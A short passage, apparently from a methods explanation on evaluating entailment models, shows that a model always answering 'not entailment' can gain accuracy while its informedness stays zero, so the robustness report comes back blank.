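The same report for a model that always answered "not entailment" would show accuracy rising from 50.5% to 60.0%. Informedness would be zero on both sets, so the entry for the share of above-chance performance kept would be blank. The verdict would be: "The model showed no ability on the clean set, so this experiment cannot measure its robustness."
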